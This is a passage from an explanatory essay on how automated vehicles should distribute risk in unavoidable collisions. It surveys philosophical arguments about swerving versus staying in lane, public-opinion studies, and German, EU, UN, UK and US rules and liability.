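A rule of least harm tends to send the vehicle towards whoever is best protected. Evans and colleagues discuss an example from Noah Goodall in which a vehicle must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Under the rule, the vehicle hits the helmeted rider, who would suffer less. This penalises the rider for taking care and could discourage others from wearing helmets.

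Choosing to hit the rider with the helmet would probably have a tiny effect on helmet use. Riders are far more likely to crash in some other way than to be one of two riders between whom a vehicle must choose, so a helmet would still be worth wearing. But the choice would be unfair even if it were rare. Deliberately hitting the rider without the helmet isn't a good answer either, because it would punish people for breaking a safety rule and cause more harm.

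The vehicle could ignore helmets and use the average harm for a motorcyclist. Nobody would then be worse off for wearing a helmet, though total harm would rise slightly because of the rare cases where a helmet would have changed the vehicle's choice. Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, warn against penalising people for using a safer mode of transport. It is still reasonable to let a car's occupants take more of the risk than a motorcyclist, because a car's weight, unlike a helmet, protects the people inside at other people's expense.

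### Counting people and ignoring their traits

Most people think the number of people harmed matters. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) reports a virtual-reality driving experiment in which participants generally spared as many people as they could. Kauppinen agrees when everyone involved is equally innocent. Evans and colleagues compare people's claims one at a time rather than adding them together.

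Counting occupants can shift danger onto a person outside the car. If the invented crate figures are treated as risks per person, a car with one occupant swerves as long as the chance of hitting the motorcyclist is below about 1.2 per cent, while a car with three accepts a chance of up to 2.2 per cent. A robotaxi can count its own passengers more easily than those in other cars, so if it counts only the people it can detect, it will favour its own passengers. Using the same average number for every occupied vehicle, including itself, would avoid this bias.

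Age is more awkward because it can count in opposite ways. Older people are much more easily injured, so a vehicle that used age to minimise harm would steer towards the younger person. Yet most surveys find that people would rather save the young. Robinson and colleagues cite one in which respondents valued saving one child aged 5 to 15 as much as saving 3.3 people aged 65 to 75.

Evans and colleagues use age in their sample ranking but note that German ethics guidelines forbid this. Leaving age out also makes practical sense because sensors can't judge it reliably. The vehicle can still slow down when it detects small figures near the kerb, because this protects children without moving the danger to anyone else.

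### Should owners choose the setting?

In 2017, the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that would let users choose how their vehicle treats them and others. The same year, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued for one mandatory setting.

The case for a mandatory setting is that everyone can end up worse off when owners choose for themselves. Suppose a selfish setting lowers an owner's risk by 1 unit a year and raises the risk to other owners by 3 units in total. Each owner gains by choosing it, whatever the others do. But if they all choose it, each owner's risk falls by 1 unit because of their own setting and rises by 3 because of the others', a net increase of 2. Pedestrians do even worse if some of the added risk falls on them, because they have no setting to change.

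Bonnefon and colleagues found that participants thought vehicles that minimise casualties were the most moral and wanted other people to have them, but preferred to have a vehicle that would protect them. Support for legally requiring a vehicle to sacrifice its passenger stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when this would save ten pedestrians.

Kauppinen would let users choose settings that affect only minor harms, or that put the users themselves at greater risk to protect others. He would not let them ensure their own survival by harming an innocent person. A regulator could follow this by setting a minimum level of protection for people outside and allowing owners to exceed it. But the owner may not be the only person in the car, and a parent who accepts more risk to protect others also accepts it for the children. Robotaxi passengers would have little say, because the operator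 sets the software for everyone.

### What people say they want

People's answers depend heavily on how researchers describe the crash. Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys in 2015 with a total of 1,928 Americans, and told respondents who would die in the crash. Pickering, Podsiadly and Burnham did not say what the injuries would be when they asked how a vehicle should be programmed, according to a research review by Robinson and colleagues. For *Who lives, who dies?* (2019), the AA, a British motoring organisation, polled 21,039 of its members.

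| Survey | Choice | Chose to risk the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Bonnefon and colleagues, 182 people | Kill one passenger or ten pedestrians | 76% |
| Bonnefon and colleagues, part of a sample of 451 | Kill one passenger or one pedestrian | 23% |
| Pickering and colleagues | Hit a barrier or one pedestrian | 92.4% |
| The AA | Hit a parked lorry, two children or an elderly couple | 54% |

For one passenger against one pedestrian, support for risking the passenger was 23 per cent in one study and 92.4 per cent in another. The most likely reason for the difference is that the second study's question involved a barrier, which doesn't sound like certain death. The second question is more realistic in that respect, because a belted occupant is much more likely than a pedestrian to survive a crash at town speeds. When Pickering and colleagues did tell participants the consequences, the participants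 chose whichever option caused the least severe injuries.

In the AA poll, 5 per cent chose to hit the children, 1 per cent chose the elderly couple and 40 per cent preferred not to say. When the AA asked members to imagine themselves as the passenger, the share choosing the lorry rose to 59 per cent. The AA called this rise surprising, but fewer people declined to answer the second question, and about 90 per cent of those who chose an option picked the lorry for each question.

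The largest survey is the Moral Machine, which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues describe in *The Moral Machine Experiment*. According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, about 2.3 million people took part. They strongly preferred to save more lives and to save the young, who were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than the old. Their preference for saving pedestrians over passengers was weak in every region. The participants were self-selected, and every outcome in the scenarios was certain.

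Surveys that force a choice between two groups give people no way to say that both should count equally. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested whether this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment when it was an option. Equal treatment was also the most common answer when the choice was between passengers and pedestrians.

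The Moral Machine team replied that the equal option sounded attractive because it didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray had used less flattering wording in a second study, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The team also published data from 585,531 users who had set their preferences on sliders. Most of the strong preferences remained, including the one for the young, but the preference for people of high social status disappeared. On the slider for passengers against pedestrians, the most common position was again equality.

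### What the surveys can justify

People may also act differently from how they answer a survey. Robinson and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants could give up money to spare someone electric shocks. Only 7 per cent said they would keep any of the money, but when the money was real, all of them kept some. In another experiment, 10 per cent said they would push a man off a footbridge to save five others, but 63 per cent did so in virtual reality.

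Still, surveys can show a regulator which rules will cause outrage, and so help it choose between rules that are defensible on other grounds. The wide support for equal treatment gives w = 1 some public backing as a starting point. But majority support doesn't make it fair to put a minority in more danger. Drivers outnumber cyclists in most places, and if they voted to protect themselves first, cyclists would have no reason to accept the result.

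Surveys in which deaths are certain also can't supply the weights that a planner needs. Someone who would sacrifice one passenger for ten pedestrians hasn't said whether a 2 per cent risk to a passenger is worth accepting to spare a pedestrian a 1 per cent risk. Geisslinger's survey included questions about probabilities, but the people in them were neither passengers nor pedestrians. Other researchers have begun to show people a car between two other road users and ask where in its lane it should drive, without assuming that anyone will die. This is closer to the decisions the software routinely makes.

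## Is swerving into someone worse than staying on course?

Suppose a car cannot stop before it reaches a man who has stepped into its lane, and can avoid him only by driving onto the pavement, where a woman is walking. Both paths carry the same chance of hitting someone and the same likely injury. A planner that adds up risks would score the two paths equally, but many people would prefer the car to stay on course. They would say that the man is already in danger, whereas swerving would endanger a woman who was safe.

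### Foot's duties and Thomson's bystander

Besides the runaway trolley, Philippa Foot discussed a judge who could prevent riots by having an innocent man executed. She thought the trolley driver may steer towards one person to spare five, but the judge may not have the man executed. According to Hölzer, Foot first explained the difference with the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms that a person merely foresees but forbids harm intended as a means to an end. The judge needs the man's death to calm the crowd, whereas the driver doesn't need anyone to be on the side track.

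Foot then decided that the distinction between the duty not to harm people and the duty to help them matters more. The duty not to harm is stricter, and the judge would break it to help others. The driver will kill someone on either track, so his duties not to harm conflict and he may choose the smaller harm.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's bystander at the switch does not fit this explanation. Throwing the switch kills one person, while leaving it alone only fails to help five. By Foot's rule the bystander should do nothing, yet Thomson originally thought it permissible to throw the switch, but not to push the large man off the footbridge. One common explanation is that the bystander redirects an existing threat, while whoever pushes the man uses his body to stop one. In 2008 Thomson changed her mind about the bystander. Hölzer takes this as a reason to stop treating redirection as an option for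 cars.

The rule against using people seldom applies to a swerve. The test is whether the manoeuvre would still work if the person weren't there. If the pavement were empty, the car would still miss the man, so hitting the woman is a side effect. The answer changes when the manoeuvre works only because of the collision. Hölzer describes a case by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair in which an empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians. Only a tiny automated car with one passenger can stop it, by driving into its path.

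In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard suggests a version of the footbridge case in which the bystander sits inside a heavy metal sphere. Strictly speaking, the sphere stops the trolley, but this makes little difference to the person inside. A planner does something close to this when it aims for an occupied car because the car is softer than a bridge pier.

### Is staying on course merely allowing harm?

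Staying on course would have a moral advantage if it only allowed harm to happen. Woollard illustrates the difference between doing harm and allowing it with Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches hospital quickly. In one case, a boulder blocks the road, and he can clear it only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it by driving into its path, but he would lose too much time. Woollard thinks Bob may drive on in the second case but may not push the boulder in the first.

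According to Woollard, a person does harm when an unbroken chain of events leads from their behaviour to the injury. Bob's push starts such a chain. When he drives on, his only link to Victor's death is that his car was not in the way. The difference matters because people's bodies are their own, so others may not interfere with Victor's body and Victor can't normally demand the use of Bob's.

A car that brakes in lane and hits the man is much more like the push. The car itself injures him, and it is there because somebody sent it down the road. Woollard describes a human driver who is too frightened to steer as the car skids towards a pedestrian. The driver does nothing, but most people would still say the driver harmed the pedestrian, because they treat a car as an extension of whoever controls it.

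An automated car acts whether it swerves or stays on course. Davnall points out that it brakes as hard as possible on either path, whereas one of the options in the trolley problem is to do nothing. The planner also recalculates the path several times a second, so to stay on course it must keep issuing the instruction to go straight.

The car is therefore like Foot's driver, who will do harm whichever way he steers and may choose the smaller harm. If the car would hit somebody on either path, the distinction between doing and allowing harm is no reason to stay in lane.

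A machine might be incapable of doing harm in this sense. The philosophers Talbot, Jenkins and Purves think beliefs and desires require consciousness, which machines lack, so they place automated machines nearer to earthquakes than to people. Nobody has a right against an earthquake, but Talbot and colleagues still hold that people can do wrong by building a machine that kills.

Woollard tests the idea with the case of a car taking a patient to hospital along a narrow road where someone is stuck. The patient will die if the car stops, but driving on would crush the person in the road. If no duty against harming people applied to cars, driving on would be acceptable, which Woollard rightly calls implausible. The person in the road needs protection whoever or whatever is steering. Society may have to settle by convention whether the maker, the owner or the car itself counts as doing the harm.

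### When the danger comes from somewhere else

The distinction matters more when the car is not the original threat. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If an automated car brakes, the crowd will die. It could save them by accelerating into the motorcycle, but that would kill the rider. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require this.

Woollard replies that this excuse may not be available if the car is empty. A human driver can object that others have no right to commandeer her body, but this objection doesn't apply to an empty car. Programming the car to intervene need not burden its programmers more than programming it not to. If people agreed that the manoeuvre was permissible and the law protected the makers, regulators could require it of any car they allow on the road. Woollard leaves open whether killing the motorcyclist is permissible.

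The case is different when the car has passengers, because it can't put itself in harm's way without endangering them too. Lawlor opposes making an occupied car block a stray vehicle heading for pedestrians, even if this would save the pedestrians.

The oncoming truck is also an outside threat to the car's occupants. If the car steered onto the pavement to avoid it, the car would become a threat to a pedestrian who had no part in the conflict. The objection to swerving is therefore stronger here than when a pedestrian is standing in the lane. The crate is an intermediate case. It fell from someone else's truck, but it can hurt the occupants only because their own car is doing 90 km/h. Swerving would shift a danger that is partly their own onto the motorcyclist, and reducing total risk by 0.001 is a weak justification for that.

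### The person on the pavement

Lawlor's own argument against swerving doesn't depend on whether staying in lane counts as doing harm. He imagines seven adults waiting to cross a road. One judges the traffic correctly and gets clear of the car's lane. Five run after her and are still in the lane when the car arrives, and one stays on the pavement. The car can brake and hit the five, swerve right and hit the woman who got clear, or swerve left and hit the person on the pavement.

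Swerving left seems clearly worse than swerving right, although each would kill one person. On a railway with three tracks and the same numbers of people at risk, neither would be worse. Lawlor concludes that the pavement explains the difference. He calls it a safe space, which a vehicle may not enter to reduce casualties if that puts someone there at risk. He extends the idea to anyone who is "not somewhere they should not be", including the first runner and the car's own passengers.

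Lawlor prefers this rule to one that blames the five, because a car can't tell why somebody is in the road. In another of his cases, a gust of wind blows two pedestrians off the pavement. In a third, a motorcyclist with a passenger jumps a red light, and the car can miss them only by hitting a cyclist in the cycle lane. The passenger did nothing wrong, but he thinks the car should stay on course, because keeping the passenger safe was the motorcyclist's responsibility.

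Lawlor refuses to accept even a 1 per cent risk to a pedestrian, arguing that a surgeon may not force a procedure with the same risk of death on a healthy young man to save five patients. He accepts that the cases differ and challenges his opponents to show that the differences matter. The surgeon needs the young man's body, while the swerve would go better if the pavement were empty, and that difference probably does matter. Ordinary driving also puts people on pavements at some small risk, so a pedestrian's presence there is better treated as a strong reason not to swerve than as an almost absolute bar.

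### Deciding before anyone is in danger

Davnall notes that designers, unlike human drivers, can't claim they had no time to think. They also don't know who the victims will be.

The same ignorance that supported counting occupants and people outside the car equally also supports disregarding the difference between swerving and staying on course. If cars that minimise deaths lower everyone's chance of dying, everyone has a reason to want them, including the people those cars will eventually hit.

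Lawlor doubts that everyone would gain. Suppose, to invent some figures, that cars which never swerve into people kill ten people a year in a city, nine in the road and one on the pavement. Cars that minimise deaths kill six, three in the road and three on the pavement. The average resident is safer, but the risk triples for someone so careful that they could only be killed on the pavement. Careful people also have less control over their own safety, because a car may now swerve onto the pavement when someone else is reckless. Lawlor adds that people may take less care if caution protects them less, which could cancel out the reduction in deaths.

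The woman on the pavement would have grounds for complaint even if a policy made every resident safer. She never agreed to it, though its defenders could say that she would have if asked beforehand. A policy of killing one healthy person to supply organs for five would also save lives overall, and Lawlor argues that even someone who needs a transplant could rationally vote against it.

But under the opposite policy, the man in the road would have grounds to complain if the car could have spared him at a small risk to somebody else. The argument from ignorance is persuasive when the added risk to bystanders is tiny and those bystanders benefit from the same policy when they cross the road, but it is much less persuasive when a swerve will probably hit someone.

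### Is the trolley problem a useful model?

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, identify three differences between programming a car and facing a runaway trolley. The people who program a car decide together, in advance, and can consider anything they find relevant. The trolley problem sets aside moral and legal responsibility, which matter a lot on a road. Its outcomes are also known for certain, while the people programming a car have to account for risk.

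The point about risk is the strongest. Davnall supports it with an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried, in which a city is deciding whether to build a stadium and construction carries a small risk of killing a worker. The planners have to decide how much to spend on safety, not whether a life is worth any amount of sport, and every level of spending leaves some risk.

A car can be unable to avoid a collision and still have enough control to choose the victim. For example, a car doing 100 km/h that is 30 m from a stationary obstacle can't stop but can still steer, and if someone is in the next lane it has to choose. Johannes Himmelreich (2018) objects that a trolley-style choice requires both an unavoidable collision and this much control. Krügel's dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, reports his view that the two seldom occur together.

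Himmelreich's better argument is political. People disagree about trolley cases and are unlikely to stop, but they have to share the same roads. Regulators therefore need rules that people with different moral views can accept, and finding the correct answer to a dilemma would not provide such rules.

Keeling compares trolley cases to idealisations in physics and thinks that engineers and philosophers could use them during design to find out which features of a situation matter morally. Lawlor compares a trolley case to a laboratory experiment, which isolates one variable and doesn't have to resemble the real world. He says critics mistake it for a scale model of a crash. Philosophers take two cases that differ in some respect and ask what explains the different verdicts. The three-track railway and seven-pedestrian cases work this way.

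This method can show that being on a pavement matters, but not how much. Engineers programming a planner need to know whether it should accept twice the total risk to keep the car off the pavement, or only a tenth more. Woollard also warns that even perfect answers to the human cases would not apply directly to cars.

### What people choose when the outcome is uncertain

In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) asked 1,638 people in two experiments about the choice between staying and swerving. In the first, with 872 participants, a pedestrian suddenly appeared in front of an automated car. The car could make an emergency stop in its lane, or swerve while braking and endanger a bystander on the pavement. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20, 50 or 80 per cent, and the chance of hitting the bystander was either 50 per cent or unknown.

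Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* reports that more than 85 per cent of participants preferred to stay in the lane, and that about 70 per cent did so when the risk to the bystander was unknown. Nobody chose to swerve when the pedestrian's risk was 20 per cent and the bystander's was 50, but a planner that minimises risk would have stayed in the lane too. The case where both risks were 50 per cent is more informative, because participants still found staying more acceptable. Meder and colleagues conclude that people see an emergency stop in the lane as a reasonable default, even when it doesn't minimise the expected loss. Participants' judgements varied considerably with the stated probabilities, so they did not apply this default rigidly.

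The second experiment, with 766 people, tested how judgements change once people know the outcome. When the car had stayed in its lane, it made no difference whether it had hit anyone. About 40 per cent thought swerving was the right policy when the car had swerved without a collision, but fewer than 20 per cent did when it had swerved and hit someone. A purely moral preference shouldn't depend on the outcome, because the car imposed the same risk on the bystander either way. People may be less forgiving when an unusual action goes wrong.

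Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, found people much less attached to the existing course. They gave 1,011 Americans one dilemma each. In the standard trolley case, 92 per cent would divert the trolley from five people to one. In another version, the five had an 80 per cent chance of surviving if the trolley stayed on course, and 49 per cent would still divert it and kill the one.

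In that version, both tracks have the same expected number of deaths, because a 20 per cent chance of five deaths averages out at one. A strong preference for leaving the danger where it is should have pushed the share well below half. Another motive, such as dread of losing five people at once, may have cancelled out that preference.

In Krügel and Uhl's third study, an empty automated car approached a narrow stretch of road and had to endanger either five road workers or one. The probability of an accident was never above 1 per cent, yet participants gave almost the same answers as they did for the trolley problem.

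Everyday driving may offer no default. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, an article with the same main title as the dissertation, 1,807 people in Germany chose where a car should drive between two other road users. Every position put someone at risk, so none left the danger where it was. The middle position had the lowest overall chance of a collision, but participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it. With five people on one side and one on the other, the average shift was roughly ten of 99 steps. Participants chose similarly when they imagined themselves in the car. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) reports similar preferences among nearly 11,000 people in eight countries.

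Other experiments count against a general preference for inaction. In *Moral judgments under uncertainty* (Song, Shou and colleagues, 2023), participants preferred sacrificing one person for a chance of saving five over letting the five die. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* used dilemmas that set pedestrians against a car's occupant. People found it more acceptable for a self-driving car to swerve when two pedestrians were at risk than when one was.

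One figure used to support swerving towards the smaller group is disputed. Paulo and Kirchmair write that 81.6 per cent of participants in Bigman and Gray's survey still wanted to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer reads the supplementary data as showing that 81.6 per cent chose equal treatment and 17.9 per cent chose to save more lives.

### A moral reason or a habit?

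People may be reluctant to swerve partly because they doubt it will work. *Decisions in moral dilemmas* suggests that people who refuse to push the man off the footbridge may not believe he would stop the trolley. Meder and colleagues' participants may similarly have suspected that a car leaving its lane is harder to control, whatever probabilities they read. That suspicion would be sensible, because a sharp swerve is physically risky.

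Their experiment also can't distinguish the habit of staying in lane from a reason like Lawlor's, because the swerve always led onto the pavement. The shift in judgement after a collision suggests habit, but the even split in the trolley study, where nobody was on a pavement, fits Lawlor's explanation better.

A clearer test would give both manoeuvres the same probabilities and vary only whether the swerve endangers someone on the pavement or a driver in the next lane. If people resisted both swerves equally, habit or distrust of swerving would be the more likely explanation. If they mainly resisted swerving onto the pavement, designers would have a reason to penalise entering the pavement much more heavily than leaving the lane.

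## What does the law require?

The legal texts on automated vehicles rank a few things, such as people above property, and one United Nations regulation sets conditions for crossing a lane marking in an emergency. The texts do not specify how much worse it is to drive onto a pavement than into the next lane. Manufacturers decide what the texts leave open, and a court may judge their decisions afterwards.

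### Germany: people before property

A German government commission on the ethics of automated driving published 20 rules in 2017. One requires software to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. Another forbids choosing between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission thought a choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation for anyone to program it in a way that is beyond ethical doubt.

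In 2021 the German parliament wrote some of this into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. In the translation that Hölzer uses, an autonomous vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the vehicle cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, the system has to consider how important each is, and human life has the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, the system must not weight the options further by personal characteristics.

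A car that has to hit either a pedestrian or a parked van must therefore hit the van, and it may not kill a person to spare a horse. The section doesn't set a level below which a risk to life can be ignored, so engineers have to set one before a car can brake for an animal. The ranking doesn't determine how the car should respond to the crate, because braking, swerving and driving over it all endanger people.

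Section 1e also does not mention how many people are at risk. The size of a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it, so the wording does not rule out a planner that adds up risks. The commission could not fully agree on this point. Its rules forbid offsetting one victim against another but allow general programming that reduces the number of people injured. Its report suggests that such programming could be acceptable if it lowers every road user's risk equally. That condition is hard to meet, as Lawlor's objection shows, because cars that minimise deaths can still put careful pedestrians in more danger.

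German constitutional law makes legislators wary of counting lives. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. That case concerned the state deliberately killing passengers, which is quite different from a carmaker setting a weight in a cost function. One argument for counting lives is that the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life, and a rule that saves more people seems to serve that duty better. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* traces the 2021 Act to the commission's report and describes the Act's treatment of dilemmas as "(non-)regulation".

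The Act doesn't rank occupants against people outside either. The commission's rules partly do, because they forbid those who help create a traffic risk from sacrificing people who have no part in it. This rule would protect a pedestrian on the pavement from a car swerving to avoid an oncoming truck, but parliament left it out of section 1e.

### The European Union: people outside count at least as much

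In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the technical requirements for fully automated vehicles that work in a defined area, on a defined route or in a car park. Its section on emergencies covers the crate, because it requires the vehicle to detect suddenly appearing obstacles, such as debris or a lost load, and to brake or steer evasively to avoid foreseeable collisions and minimise the risk to everyone involved.

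The regulation repeats the German ban on weighing personal characteristics and adds that protecting people outside the vehicle must not be "subordinated" to protecting those inside. This rules out values below 1 for the weight w used earlier. Every value from 1 upwards appears to remain lawful, and with the invented crate figures, that range allows all three responses. A car that unlawfully put its occupants first would also swerve, so an authority couldn't detect the breach by watching the manoeuvre. It would have to examine how the software makes its choice.

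The regulation also requires the vehicle to consider road users' vulnerability. A planner may presumably treat a cyclist as easier to injure than a driver, since the difference depends on how each is travelling. Using the same injury curves to treat a 70-year-old pedestrian as more fragile than a 25-year-old would probably count as weighing a personal characteristic. Wearing a helmet falls somewhere between the two, and the regulation doesn't mention it.

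Some duties apply before an emergency starts. The vehicle must drive in anticipation of vulnerable road users, including ones it can't yet see. After a collision like the one in Santa Monica, an authority applying this rule could question the vehicle's approach speed as well as its braking.

After an accident, the vehicle must aim to stop and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It may not resume normal operation until its own checks or a human operator confirm that it is in a safe state. This wording might not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, because the Cruise robotaxi stopped and then pulled over, and pulling over is a common minimal risk manoeuvre.

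The dilemma clause remains in force unchanged. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended other parts of the rules in March 2026, mainly for automated valet parking. It also prepares for lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year, starting with valet parking. A valet-parking system must now avoid *all* collisions with anyone or anything that is in its path, crosses it or cuts in. The maximum speed is 30 km/h, and the manufacturer must set a limit that suits the car park. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 s needs about 7 m to stop from 30 km/h and about 1.3 m from 10 km/h. In a narrow car park, the practical way to comply is to drive very slowly, much as Johansson and Nilsson recommend.

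In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission doubted that regulators could prescribe exactly what a vehicle should do in an unavoidable crash. It proposed instead that the vehicle's behaviour be accepted as ethical if it follows from how the vehicle distributes risk all the time, with the aims of improving safety and reducing inequality between different kinds of road user. The Munich planner works broadly like this. The group's recommendations aren't binding, and they would be harder to enforce than a ban on using age, which an authority can check by inspecting the software's inputs.

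### The United Nations: when a car may leave its lane

Regulation 157 contains the most detailed legal test for a swerve. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorway-like roads and prompt a human to take over when they reach their limits. According to the United Nations, the first version took effect in January 2021. It applied at speeds up to 60 km/h and did not let the car cross a lane marking while evading an obstacle. The version in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies at speeds up to 130 km/h and recognises an "evasive lane crossing".

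The system may perform an emergency manoeuvre when there is an "imminent collision risk", meaning a collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid. At 90 km/h, this includes any stationary obstacle less than 62.5 m ahead. Stopping before the crate at 35 m would take 8.9 m/s², so the crate poses an imminent collision risk. The regulation also lists a load falling from a truck as an event that should prompt the system to ask the driver to take over, but Hölzer points out that asking moments before a collision serves no purpose, so the system has to decide alone.

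According to Hölzer, the car may then evade the obstacle only if doing so is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking. It must not cause a collision with anyone in its predicted path, or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

With the invented figures, whether the swerve meets these conditions depends on how they are read. Swerving around the crate has a slightly lower total risk than braking, so it passes the safety comparison if the authority looks at the total. It fails if people outside the vehicle have to be at least as safe as under braking, because their risk rises from 0.004 to 0.006. The swerve also has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the motorcyclist. Since no prediction is certain, someone has to decide how small a chance counts as not causing a collision.

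The regulation requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, and it doesn't generally forbid swerving. This requirement resembles the last rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and it is hard to reconcile with a car that never leaves its lane even when the next one is clearly empty. But the regulation's reference models of a careful driver include only braking, so a manufacturer can meet that benchmark without showing that its car can avoid a collision by steering.

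### The new global rules

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. The systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two sets of rules because the participating countries belong to different treaties. UN News expected both to take effect in about a month, but Regulation 185, which is for countries that use type approval, will take longer. A legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives those countries six months to object. The regulation will enter into force in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

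The other text is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country adopts through its own procedures. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the January draft, under which the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. The draft sets no numerical thresholds. The manufacturer instead presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

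That wording gives a manufacturer some reason to prefer braking. If the car brakes and still hits the crate, the truck's loose load caused the collision, but if the car swerves into a motorcyclist, the car's own driving caused that collision. The draft requires the car to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision, but it doesn't specify which of two collisions the car should choose.

Officials are still discussing how to apply the rules. One proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would remove collisions as an example of a failure to meet the requirements, since some collisions are unavoidable or not the system's fault. Another would count animals as road users. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) includes a meeting report in which some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond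 to insects. They left the question for later talks, although the draft already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as cyclist behaviour.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission had considered asking for vehicles safer than the average driver, or as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault. The Act's standard is more demanding than one based on the average driver.

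The Act doesn't prescribe a manoeuvre. A careful driver might brake for the crate, but would probably have dropped back from a truck with a badly secured load before the crate fell. A fleet could also reach the required level of safety overall while still responding badly to rare obstacles. British road-marking rules already excuse a driver who crosses a double white line to avoid an accident, so crossing the line doesn't by itself make a swerve unlawful. In 2025 the government planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

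### The United States: a rule about braking

US federal law has no equivalent of the German or EU dilemma clauses. Its closest rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024 for new cars and light trucks. As issued, the standard takes effect in September 2029, but the main carmakers' association challenged it in court in January 2025. Cars must be able to stop short of a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and brake for pedestrians. The standard does not test steering. It has a small requirement about driving over objects, which is that the car must not brake hard by itself for a steel plate of the kind that covers holes at roadworks.

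Other federal work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly concerned older standards that assume a human driver. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes research into how 81 existing standards apply to new designs such as automated vehicles. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that on 3 June 2026 the agency published 14 final rules removing obsolete text. In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's powers over automated vehicles and is meant to replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

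NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) also invited views on the draft global rules. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy them into federal regulations, partly because federal standards must be specific and objective. NHTSA can still act when driving software proves dangerous. The Waymo recalls over the utility pole and the flooded road addressed software that had driven vehicles into hazards, even though no written rule covered what it could drive into.

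### Who answers for a programmed swerve?

Suppose the car swerves around the crate and hits the motorcyclist. In Germany, the rider can claim from the vehicle's holder, usually its owner or operator, without proving that anyone made a mistake. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* notes that a 2017 change doubled the maximum compensation for personal injury to €10 million when automated functions are driving. In Britain, the insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The rider doesn't have to show that braking would have been better, but the manufacturer may still have to argue that point with the holder or the insurer.

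Under American law, liability usually depends on whether somebody was at fault or a product was defective. In a negligence case, the court compares the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person. Under a well-known formula from 1947, omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. This closely resembles a planner's calculation, so a company that minimises risk can explain its reasoning in terms a court already knows.

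A human driver who swerved could also rely on the sudden-emergency doctrine. In states that recognise it, the jury takes into account that someone facing an unexpected danger has no time to weigh the options. The doctrine doesn't protect a driver whose own carelessness created the emergency, for example by following the truck too closely.

The doctrine fits a programmed swerve badly because it makes allowance for human panic, whereas engineers chose the software's priorities months earlier. The company can reply that nobody foreseen this particular scene, and that the car's sensors had 1.4 seconds and a poor view of the next lane. Those facts affect whether the swerve was reasonable, but they don't excuse a bad priority, because the company had plenty of time to test what the car would do when it calculated a 30 per cent chance that a motorcyclist was in that lane.

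There is little case law. In 2018 a motorcyclist sued General Motors, alleging that a Cruise test car had driven negligently when it abandoned a lane change and moved back into him. The parties settled, so the court never decided how careful the car had to be.

The rider could also claim that the software's design was defective. In many states this means showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and braking in lane is an obvious candidate. The rider's experts could rerun the crash with the swerve disabled. The company would answer that the court should judge the swerving rule across all the emergencies where it applies, including those where swerving saved someone. Average crash rates would not be enough to support that argument, because the rider is proposing to change one rule in the same car, not to put a human back in charge.

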